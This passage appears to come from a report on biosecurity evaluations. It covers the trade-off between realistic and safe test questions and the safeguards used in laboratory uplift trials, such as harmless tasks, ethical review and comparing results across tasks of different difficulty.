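The more closely a test resembles weapons work, the more dangerous its contents are. SecureBio describes this trade-off for written tests. A developer may have to keep the most relevant questions private, which prevents outsiders from checking them. Sharing the questions with auditors helps a little.

Laboratory trials create two further hazards. Participants learn practical skills, and the published results may reveal where novices get stuck. Hong and colleagues limited the first hazard by choosing harmless materials and tasks that did not fit together into one biological process. Their advisory board assessed the risks of publication before authorising it. Romero-Severson and colleagues say the task must stay safe even if a participant makes any likely mistake. They also want observers present at all times, formal ethical review and payments that don't pressure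 people to take part.

Researchers could publish the gap between the protocol and mentor groups on a task such as growing yeast without revealing much of use to an attacker, but they would learn less about weapons work than they would from a more realistic trial. To reduce that uncertainty safely, they could repeat the trial with several harmless tasks that require different levels of skill and see how much the gap changes. If it were about 40 points for every task, they could reasonably expect a large gap elsewhere, but if it ranged from 5 to 60, the yeast result alone would be a poor predictor of the gap on other tasks.
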